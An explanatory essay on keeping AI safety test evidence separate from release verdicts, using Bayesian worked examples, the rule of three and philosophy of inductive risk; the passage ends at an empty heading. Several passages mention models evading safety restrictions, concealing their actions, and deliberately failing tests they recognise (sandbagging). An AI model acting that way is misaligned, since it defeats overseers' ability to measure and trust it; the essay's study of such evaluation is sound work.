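# Keeping safety evidence separate from safety verdicts in AI evaluation

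## From test record to safety verdict

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or tends to behave in ways that might lead to it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run many of these tests before they release a new model, then publish the results, usually in the same document as their judgement that the model is safe enough to release. A count of failed attempts is the same for every reader, but whether the remaining risk is worth taking also depends on how much risk a person will accept, which no test of the model can measure. When a company mixes the results with its judgement, a reader who is more or less cautious than the company has trouble working out which parts of the document she can still rely on. Keeping them separate lets reviewers with different tolerances for risk start from the same evidence and see where their conclusions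 differ.

### The tests and the people who run them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the tests into two groups. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The paper lists nine such abilities, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, helping to obtain weapons, and "self-proliferation", which means escaping from the developer's computers and running copies elsewhere. Alignment evaluations measure what a model is inclined to do with its abilities, such as whether it pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, or resists being shut down.

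A company needs both because risk depends on ability and inclination together. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own goals are bad. Under that rule, convincing evidence that a model lacks the ability is reassuring by itself. If the model has the ability, the verdict depends more on safeguards and alignment evaluations. Whether an ability is dangerous also depends on how it could lead to harm, so *FUSE* (2026), a framework for capability testing, defines a dangerous capability relative to a threat model, an account of who would do what harm and by what means.

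In automated tests, the model works through a task and software scores the result. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and rate what they get. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. To test alignment, developers stage situations in which a model could misbehave, and they also monitor it during ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the company caught the model getting around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored during internal use.

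Developers do most of this testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to take part, but they thought the developer's own work was irreplaceable because its staff know how the model was developed and have deeper access to it. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outside testers for some, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the company that wants to release the model. This doesn't prove bias, but it gives outsiders a good reason to want the evidence in a form they can judge for themselves.

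### Where the results appear

Most results reach the public in a system card, the document that a laboratory publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Some laboratories call it a "model card" or "model report". In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complained that many of these documents contain too little information about how the developers ran their tests and how the results shaped their judgement of the model.

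A risk report is wider in scope, gathering the evidence for and against risk at a company as a whole, whether or not it concludes how high the risk is. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to a new risk report every three to six months. These reports cover safeguards as well as models, including some models that the company uses only internally, and they do reach conclusions. In the August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), the company bases its rating of the risk from misaligned models on eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

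*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes the case and someone else reviews it. A decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, then acts on it, assuming the system is unsafe unless they find the argument convincing. Unlike a system card, which can simply report test scores, a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough.

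### Five steps from a test to a decision

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network without human guidance. It cannot test this on a real company, so it builds a practice network and has the model attack that instead. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for the task the laboratory cares about. The model makes 60 attempts and fails every time. Five steps separate those 60 failures from a decision to release the model.

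| Step | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What the testers did and observed | The model version, its tools and time limit, the design of the network, the scoring rule, 60 transcripts and scores |
| Finding | A statement that follows from the record alone | "0 of 60 attempts succeeded" |
| Interpretation | What a reader infers about the model's real capabilities or dispositions | "The model cannot reliably break into networks like this on its own" |
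| Risk estimate | A probability, range or level for a stated harm | "There is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that, within a year of release, the model causes a break-in costing over $1 billion" |
| Verdict | The conclusion that the risk is or is not acceptable for a stated decision | "The risk is acceptable for general release" |

Going from the record to the finding takes little more than counting. The scoring rule belongs in the record because it can change the count. If the model got into the network on one attempt but failed to copy the target file, the rule determines whether the score is 0 or 1 out of 60. Two people who apply the same rule to the same transcripts should reach the same finding. If they do not, one of them has made a mistake that the other can point to.

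Interpreting the score requires assumptions that the score can't confirm. The practice network has to resemble real ones in the ways that matter. The testers must have made a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). The model must also have been trying. It might have refused some tasks because of its safety training, or held back because it recognised that it was probably being tested (evaluation awareness). Luck could also explain the result, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 60 more than half the time.

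One evaluation in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that would slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. The model met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 viruses, below Anthropic's lowest level of concern, which was set at 10 of 10. Anthropic warned that the automatic grading could reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not, and it plans to retire the test. The result is still valid as a record of how the model scored, but it supports very little, in either direction, about what the model could do in a laboratory.

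A risk estimate requires a threat model. For the break-in example, someone has to judge how many people would try such an attack, what they could do without the model, and how often the company's safeguards would stop them. The 60 attempts help answer only some of these questions. They tested the model working alone. A model that cannot break in alone might still save a skilled attacker weeks of work. The estimate also depends on what the reviewer believed before the test, for instance from watching earlier models attempt similar tasks.

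The verdict adds an acceptance threshold, which is the highest probability of a stated harm at which a given reviewer would still approve the decision. In the example, a reviewer who accepts 1 in 1,000 will approve the release, while one who accepts only 1 in 100,000 will refuse it, even if she agrees with every line of the table above the verdict. She might still allow a small trial with a few vetted customers, because the verdict also depends on what is being decided. It also takes account of the benefits of release, which are absent from the first four steps. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified, and leaves the final decision to the chief executive and a designated officer.

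Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on two long virology tasks. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the company's 0.80 threshold for notable ability. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to significantly help someone with basic technical training who wanted a known type of biological weapon. It then rated the catastrophic risk as "low, but still not negligible" and released the model. The high scores and the low rating are compatible because the rating also depends on safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous exchanges and limits on who may use the less restricted version. A reader who doubts the rating would learn more from examining those safeguards than from rerunning the virology tasks.

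### Capability thresholds and acceptance thresholds

Most thresholds in laboratories' safety policies are of a different kind from the reviewer's 1 in 1,000. They are capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or reporting. For example, Anthropic's policy uses "significant help to someone with basic technical training". This describes what a model can do and gives no probability of harm.

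An acceptance threshold is most naturally stated as a number. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches 1 in 10 million per year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but it shows how much more a reader would know if companies stated such a number.

Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself make a model unacceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety policy. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI released it with protections that the company's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly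 stronger. The threshold had served its purpose of triggering more safeguards, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and it tacitly judged that it was when it released the model.

The opposite mistake, reading "The model does not cross the threshold" as a safety verdict, is easier to make. The statement is an interpretation of test results, and it supports a verdict only if models below the threshold are safe enough, which someone has to argue for. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must justify the policy's choice of thresholds as well as show that the developer followed the policy. Whoever chose each capability threshold had some idea of tolerable risk in mind, so the policy may rely on an acceptance threshold that nobody wrote down.

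### How one sentence can merge the steps

The sentence "The model does not pose a significant risk," written about the 60 failed break-ins, combines an interpretation (the model lacks the skill), a risk estimate (the chance of harm is small) and a verdict (a chance that small does not matter). The word "significant" covers both the size of the risk and whether it is acceptable. A reader who disagrees cannot tell which part she disagrees with, and the company can reply to whichever part is easiest to defend.

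In an April 2026 risk assessment, for example, Anthropic reported that it had seen a model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. It did not believe that this implied "a significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions". Anthropic rightly put the observation before the judgement, but the judgement leaves open what the risk is elevated above, how much elevation would be significant, and how bad an action must be to count as significantly harmful.

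Headings can also merge steps. Anthropic's policy lists the "factual information" that a risk report must contain separately from its "risk analyses", which is close to the separation described here. But the "executive summary of findings" in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes ratings such as "very low" and the conclusion that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test for society. Under the five steps, the ratings are risk estimates and the conclusion is a verdict.

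A reader who sees only a safety rating cannot tell whether a change to it corrects an editing error or reflects a new assessment of the risk. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" because the summary did not match the body of the document. In August it changed its rating from "very low" to "low", and explained in the later card that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

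### Where reviewers part

Two careful reviewers can study the same 60 transcripts and disagree about whether to release the model. They may interpret the test differently, have started with different beliefs, or accept different levels of risk.

A dispute about what the test shows is the most practical of these. If a reviewer thinks the model would have succeeded with better tools or more time, the laboratory can supply them and run the test again. If the reviewer thinks the practice network was unrealistic, the laboratory can build a more realistic one.

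Differences in prior belief take longer to resolve. A reviewer who has watched five similar models fail at network attacks will take 60 more failures as confirmation. A colleague who saw a rival's model succeed last month may suspect that something went wrong with the test. Both can be reasonable, and further results should bring them closer if they agree on what the test measures, but they may need far more than 60 attempts.

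More testing won't settle a disagreement between a reviewer who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of the harm and one who accepts 1 in 100,000. They can argue about the benefits of release, who bears the risk, and whether those people had any say. If they still disagree, someone with the authority to set the threshold has to do so.

A disagreement is useful when the people involved can say what they disagree about and a reader can tell whether more evidence would settle it. A dispute over "safe" or "not safe" shows neither. METR (2026) was more specific in its review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report, where the company had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR had seen some non-public material, and in the original version of its review it wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This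 objection is about how well the evidence supports the risk estimate. Someone could share it and still suspect that the risk is very low, and Anthropic could try to answer it with better evidence or a better argument. If METR had accepted the estimate but replied that even a very low risk was too much, more test results would not have helped, and Anthropic would have had to defend the amount of risk it was prepared to take.

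## How the same evidence yields different verdicts

Reviewers can agree that the model from the laboratory discussed earlier failed all 60 attempts to break into a practice network, yet disagree about whether to release it. Two short formulas show how. The first turns a test result into a probability that the model is dangerous, and the second turns that probability into a decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model is either dangerous, meaning that its release would lead to a billion-dollar break-in, or harmless, meaning that it would not. The probabilities below are illustrative, and far higher than a real laboratory would hope for.

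### From a test result to a probability

Before the test, each reviewer thinks there is some chance that the model is dangerous. This is her prior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability she should hold afterwards (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(dangerous | 60 failures) = P(60 failures | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(60 failures)

The same equation holds with "harmless" in place of "dangerous". Dividing one by the other cancels the last term and leaves a simpler rule:

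posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is P(60 failures | dangerous) divided by P(60 failures | harmless). If the ratio is 1, the result was equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is harmless.

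Suppose a dangerous model would fail all 60 attempts with probability 0.10 and a harmless one with probability 0.95, since even a harmless model might get in once through a flaw in the practice network. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A reviewer who starts with a 5% probability that the model is dangerous has prior odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. After 60 failures, the odds fall to about 0.0055, a probability of 0.55%.

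Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous, and 50 of those would fail every attempt. Of the 9,500 harmless models, 9,025 would fail every attempt. So 50 of the 9,075 models that fail every attempt would be dangerous, or 0.55%.

The prior usually comes from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining their judgement with new test results in this way, but warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, widely publicised failure.

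### From a probability to a decision

Let B be the benefit of releasing a harmless model and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and count withholding the model as zero. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average it is worth doing when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which rearranges to:

p < B/(B + L)

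The right-hand side is the reviewer's acceptance threshold. It is 1% if she thinks the loss would be 99 times the benefit, and 0.1% if she thinks it would be 999 times the benefit.

Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the four outcomes a doctor compares: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. The doctor treats when the probability of disease is above her threshold, whereas a laboratory releases a model when the risk is below its own. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision.

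Doctors still disagree about where to set the threshold. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, it depends on how much weight individual clinicians and patients give to each risk and benefit, and there is no consensus on the best way to determine it. AI reviewers have even less information for setting a threshold, because doctors at least have records of what happened to earlier patients.

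### Four reviewers and one test

Four reviewers now read the same 60 transcripts. All of them think a harmless model would fail every attempt with probability 0.95.

| Reviewer | Prior | Chance that a dangerous model fails all 60 | Probability after the test | Acceptance threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.55% | 1% | Approve |
| 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.55% | 0.1% | Refuse |
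| 3 | 20% | 0.10 | 2.6% | 1% | Refuse |
| 4 | 5% | 0.50 | 2.7% | 1% | Refuse |

Reviewers 1 and 2 disagree only about how much risk to accept. Both put the danger at 0.55%, but Reviewer 2 refuses because she thinks the loss would be 999 times the benefit.

Reviewers 1 and 3 differ in their priors. The test cuts both reviewers' odds by the same factor, but Reviewer 3 starts higher and ends at 2.6%.

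Reviewers 1 and 4 disagree about what the test shows. Reviewer 4 might think there is a four-in-nine chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and fail on purpose. She agrees with Reviewer 1 that a dangerous model that tried to succeed would fail all 60 attempts with probability 0.10. For her, the probability that a dangerous model fails all 60 is therefore 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.10 = 0.50. Her likelihood ratio is 0.53, so the 60 failures only roughly halve her odds that the model is dangerous.

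Reviewers 3 and 4 reach almost the same probability and the same verdict for unrelated reasons. A three-to-one vote against release would hide this. It would also hide that better evidence about whether the model was trying might satisfy Reviewer 4 but would not change Reviewer 2's mind.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) combines the two formulas to calculate how strong the evidence must be. A reviewer should approve only if the likelihood ratio is no greater than B/L divided by her prior odds. Reviewer 1's limit is 0.19, and the test result meets it with a likelihood ratio of 0.105. The limits for Reviewers 2 and 3 are 0.019 and 0.04, so the same result is too weak for them. Reviewer 4 has the same limit as Reviewer 1, but she assigns the result a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which is above that limit.

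### What zero successes can rule out

A reader who doesn't want to choose a prior can work out which success rates are implausible given the observed failures. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate and call this the rule of three. For 60 attempts, the bound is about 5%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 60 attempts less than one time in 20.

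A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous. If 1% of its attempts succeed, an attacker who runs it 1,000 times could expect about ten break-ins.

With fewer attempts, the bound is much looser. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed on all ten attempts, while GPT-5.5, released in April, succeeded on two of ten. The exact upper bound for zero successes in ten is 26%, which is above GPT-5.5's observed 20%. Those counts alone are not enough to be confident that the older model was worse at the task.

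The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from a small trial. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model materially helps novices. So small a sample supports a weaker conclusion, because a few participants could easily show no clear benefit even if a model provided one. The developer did treat the trial as only one piece of evidence about biological risk.

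More attempts would tighten the bound, but it would still apply only to the conditions of the test, including the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Anterola and colleagues note that models did better on the 32-step network as testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds at one budget might succeed at a larger one.

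The choice of tasks matters just as much. Kaur points out that a model could be harmless on almost everything a test samples and harmful on much of what people ask after release. Clean test results, however many there are, can't set an upper limit on the harm rate after release unless there is some reason to think the test tasks resemble what people will ask. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for trials that found no side effects, but also tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

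Rare harms are especially hard to rule out. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts in which an unacceptable model would give a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. A clean result, with no harmful answers, has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which would lower a reviewer's probability that the model is unacceptable from 5% to only 3.9%. A single harmful answer has a ratio of 1.54, so it is somewhat stronger evidence against the model than a clean result is in its favor. If both harm rates were ten times higher, a clean result would have a ratio of about 0.07 and would be strong evidence of safety.

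Suppose a cautious regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator would need 915 clean prompts if an unacceptable model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it does so 0.01% of the time. The largest public test suite that Kaur reviewed had only 2,100 prompts.

### What "passed" leaves out

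A test can fail a harmless model (a false alarm) or pass a dangerous one (a miss). In the example so far, one success in 60 was enough to fail the model, so the probability of a false alarm was 5% and the probability of a miss was 10%.

Suppose the laboratory decides that one success might be a fluke and still passes a model that succeeds once. If a dangerous model succeeds on 3.8% of attempts and a harmless one on 0.085%, rates chosen to match the earlier figures, false alarms fall to about 0.1% but misses rise to 33%. The laboratory then reports only that the model passed.

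| What Reviewer 1 learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 succeeded | 0.105 | 0.55% |
| 1 of 60 succeeded | 4.8 | 20% |
| "Passed" (0 or 1 of 60) | 0.34 | 1.7% |

Reviewer 1 would approve the model after 0 successes and firmly refuse it after 1. If she is told only that the model passed, she has to average over the two cases, and she refuses a model she might have approved had she known the count. She can do this averaging only if she knows the pass mark and both error rates.

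The pass mark also depends on values. Someone who worries mostly about delaying useful models will tolerate more misses, and someone who worries about disasters will tolerate more false alarms. Setting the pass mark involves the same comparison of B and L as setting an acceptance threshold, so "passed", unlike the count, includes a small part of the laboratory's verdict.

Kaur makes a related complaint about attack success rates, which report how often testers got harmful behaviour out of a model. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which makes it nearly as strong evidence as the 60 failed break-ins. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of harmless models, the ratio is only 0.67. A reader who knows only the 90% figure cannot tell which ratio applies.

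### Tests that fail for the same reason

Likelihood ratios are easy to multiply and therefore easy to misuse. If a laboratory ran two sets of tests, each with a ratio of 0.105, the product would be 0.011. That would take Reviewer 1 from 5% to 0.06%, low enough to satisfy even Reviewer 2's threshold. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if a dangerous model that fails one set is no more likely than any other dangerous model to fail the second. Reviewer 4 would reject that assumption because a model that recognises tests would hold back in both. She thinks a dangerous model would fail both with probability 0.45, rather than the 0.25 obtained by multiplying 0.50 by 0.50. Using 0.25 would make the two sets look far more convincing than they are.

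The same thing can happen within one set of attempts. If the 60 attempts were ten small variations on each of six strategies, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in a group, they would be equivalent to about 32 independent attempts under the standard correction. The rule-of-three bound would then rise from 5% to roughly 9.5%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation and recommends also reporting an interval from a model that represents the correlation directly when the grouping makes a material difference. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one independent trial if each prompt responds to the model's last answer.

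The likelihoods are often guesses. The 0.10 in the example depends on how dangerous models behave, and the laboratory may never have tested one. Kaur suggests running the same test on a model known to have the ability, which would show how often the test detects it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even with that figure, a reviewer would have to judge whether the new model might behave differently under test.

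In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether each test result was more likely if Google DeepMind's claim about its model was true than if it was false. They used categories such as "moderate" and "weak" confirmation instead of publishing likelihood ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured. The categories avoid false precision, but readers cannot calculate with "weak" and may interpret it quite differently from one another. A range of ratios, with reasons, would be more useful when reviewers can defend one. Whether anyone can choose such numbers without value judgements is a separate dispute.

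### Models of risk

For real harms, a reviewer needs to know more than the chance that a model is dangerous. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate each factor without AI, then estimate how it would change if attackers had a model with a given test score. This produces a distribution of possible damage, which a reader can use to find the probability of losses above a chosen amount.

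*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. For one of them, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them, and then revised them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success at each step. Experts simulated by a language model gave much lower estimates of total risk, sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimates.

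Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They see more value in helping experts find where they disagree, which even a rough model can help with. Two reviewers whose totals differ by a factor of ten can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

There are still reasons to doubt the totals. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, usually without justification. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different steps tend to rise together. A risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Nobody can check the predictions against past AI catastrophes either, because there haven't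 been any. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that asking experts for the total annual risk would give better estimates. That may be true, but a single total would make it harder to see why two experts disagree.

### Who sets the threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed limits on risk itself. For example, a company might require that its model not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered these risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

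Anterola and colleagues tried to put this into practice for several companies at once. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number. For cyberattacks, they estimated that a company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the added expected damage below $1 billion a year. That figure depends on the group's guesses about many parameters and on a $500 billion estimate of global cybercrime damage, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards doesn't use these numbers. It is a capability threshold, met once a model can complete the 32-step attack at least occasionally within 100 million tokens.

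Other industries state acceptable probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, or compare a model's risk with some baseline. The Beam trial used Kimi K3 as its baseline. Such a comparison can show that a release adds little risk, but the total risk may still be too high, and each company can choose a different baseline.

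The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), commits companies that sign it to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" and to explain how these guide their decisions. Publishing a threshold would let outsiders see how much risk a company tolerates, but it could also pressure the company to underestimate risks. Respondents to a *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may do so, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

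OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion in which participants cautioned against borrowing safety limits from other industries, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft might fail and have decades of flights to learn from. An AI company that adopted their limit would have no comparable way to show that its model met it.

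### Losses without a price

The threshold formula also requires B and L to be in the same units. That is manageable for a ransomware attack, where both are mostly money. It is much harder when the benefit is cheaper software and the loss is thousands of deaths, particularly if the people who would die are not the ones who would gain. Two reviewers may agree on every consequence of a release but not on how to turn those consequences into a ratio.

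In extreme cases the formula gives no useful guidance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. An infinite L makes the acceptance threshold zero. No test can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero, so the reviewer would have to refuse every model, even one a thousand times safer than the last. She can avoid this by giving the loss an enormous finite value, but her verdict then depends heavily on a figure that nobody can check.

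A reviewer can also refuse to weigh risks against benefits for certain harms. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit the weapons outright. This reviewer would not change her verdict even if a release promised ten times the benefit. She would still need a standard of evidence for deciding when a model falls under the prohibition, and another reviewer could reasonably choose a different standard.

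## Whether evidence can be reported without value judgements

Separating evidence from verdicts works only if testers can report the evidence without first judging how much an error would matter. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible. Most of their examples come from medicine and toxicology, but AI testers make similar choices when they decide how hard to test a model, how to grade an unclear result and when to stop.

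### Accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner thought the usual reasons for saying that science involves values were weak. Scientists may choose their topics for moral reasons, and they have ordinary human biases, but neither fact shows that values belong in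 the reasoning itself.

Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk, after the philosopher Carl Hempel's later term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. It applies to routine statistics too, because researchers must choose how often they are willing to be wrong. The rule of three allows a 5% chance of error by convention. After the 60 failed break-ins, it gives an upper bound of 5% on the model's success rate. A reviewer who will tolerate only a 1% chance of error gets an upper bound of about 7%.

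A laboratory that writes "The model cannot reliably break into networks like this on its own" has accepted a hypothesis. If Rudner is right, it has also judged how bad an error would be, two steps before the verdict. This can happen even when nobody has a decision to make. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a contest in which researchers used machine learning to predict people's life outcomes, with poor results. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective, while the opposite error could lead governments to expect too much of algorithms.

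### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve values, and concluded that scientists should not accept any. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability may be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would still give the vet the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each decide whether it is high enough.

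The threshold formula relies on the same division of labour. Testers supply the probability of danger, and each reviewer supplies her own values for benefit and loss.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that determining that a probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view does not closely match ordinary scientific practice, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

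Jeffrey's answer is more convincing about belief than about publication. A tester can be 0.55% confident that a model is dangerous without accepting some further claim about her confidence. But if she publishes the figure, she has to decide that her analysis is good enough for other people to rely on. Two of the reviewers in the earlier example reached different probabilities from the same 60 failures because they disagreed about whether a dangerous model might fail on purpose. If a laboratory published only the lower figure, it would be taking a side in that disagreement.

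### Values in the data

Jeffrey also assumed that the scientist already has the evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that value judgements help to shape that evidence. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists later reclassified the slides of female rats' livers twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once at the request of the paper industry, and the number of tumours changed each time. The seven pathologists in the last group disagreed about how to classify the slides and settled it by a vote.

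Pathologists have to lean one way or the other when they classify borderline growths. Calling them all harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which could hurt the public, while calling them all cancerous makes it look more dangerous, which could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help if borderline cases were spread evenly across the groups, but most were in the two higher-dose groups, where the livers showed other signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

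People who grade AI transcripts have the same problem. Reviewer 1 in the earlier example would approve the model if it never succeeded and reject it if it succeeded once, so her verdict could depend on how a grader scores a single attempt in which the model got in but failed to copy the target file. The laboratory could mix in transcripts from older models and hide which model produced each one, but graders might still recognise the new model because it gets further than the older ones.

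Evaluators must choose how much effort to put into elicitation. If the model fails after two days of work on its prompts and tools, another two weeks might reveal the skill, but would cost money and delay a model that may be harmless. Evaluators must also choose how many attempts to run. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would probably fail 60 attempts in a row, but would fail 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Whether the extra 240 attempts are worth running depends on how much it would matter to miss such a model. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) describes the choice of an evaluation as a trade-off between the information gained, the ethical harms and the cost. Making that trade-off requires giving each some weight.

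Some choices that the evidence leaves open are made for practical reasons and don't express a moral view. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, points out that climate scientists may add a process to their model because they already have the code for it. Similarly, a tester might stop after two days because another team needs the practice network. But if the tester stopped because of a release date, someone had already decided that the date mattered more than further testing.

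Douglas thought values should play little role when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would affect nothing outside the research. She also agreed with Hempel that, once the background assumptions are fixed, values do not determine whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. In AI evaluation, this means that wanting a model to be safe is never evidence that it is safe.

### Reporting more than one answer

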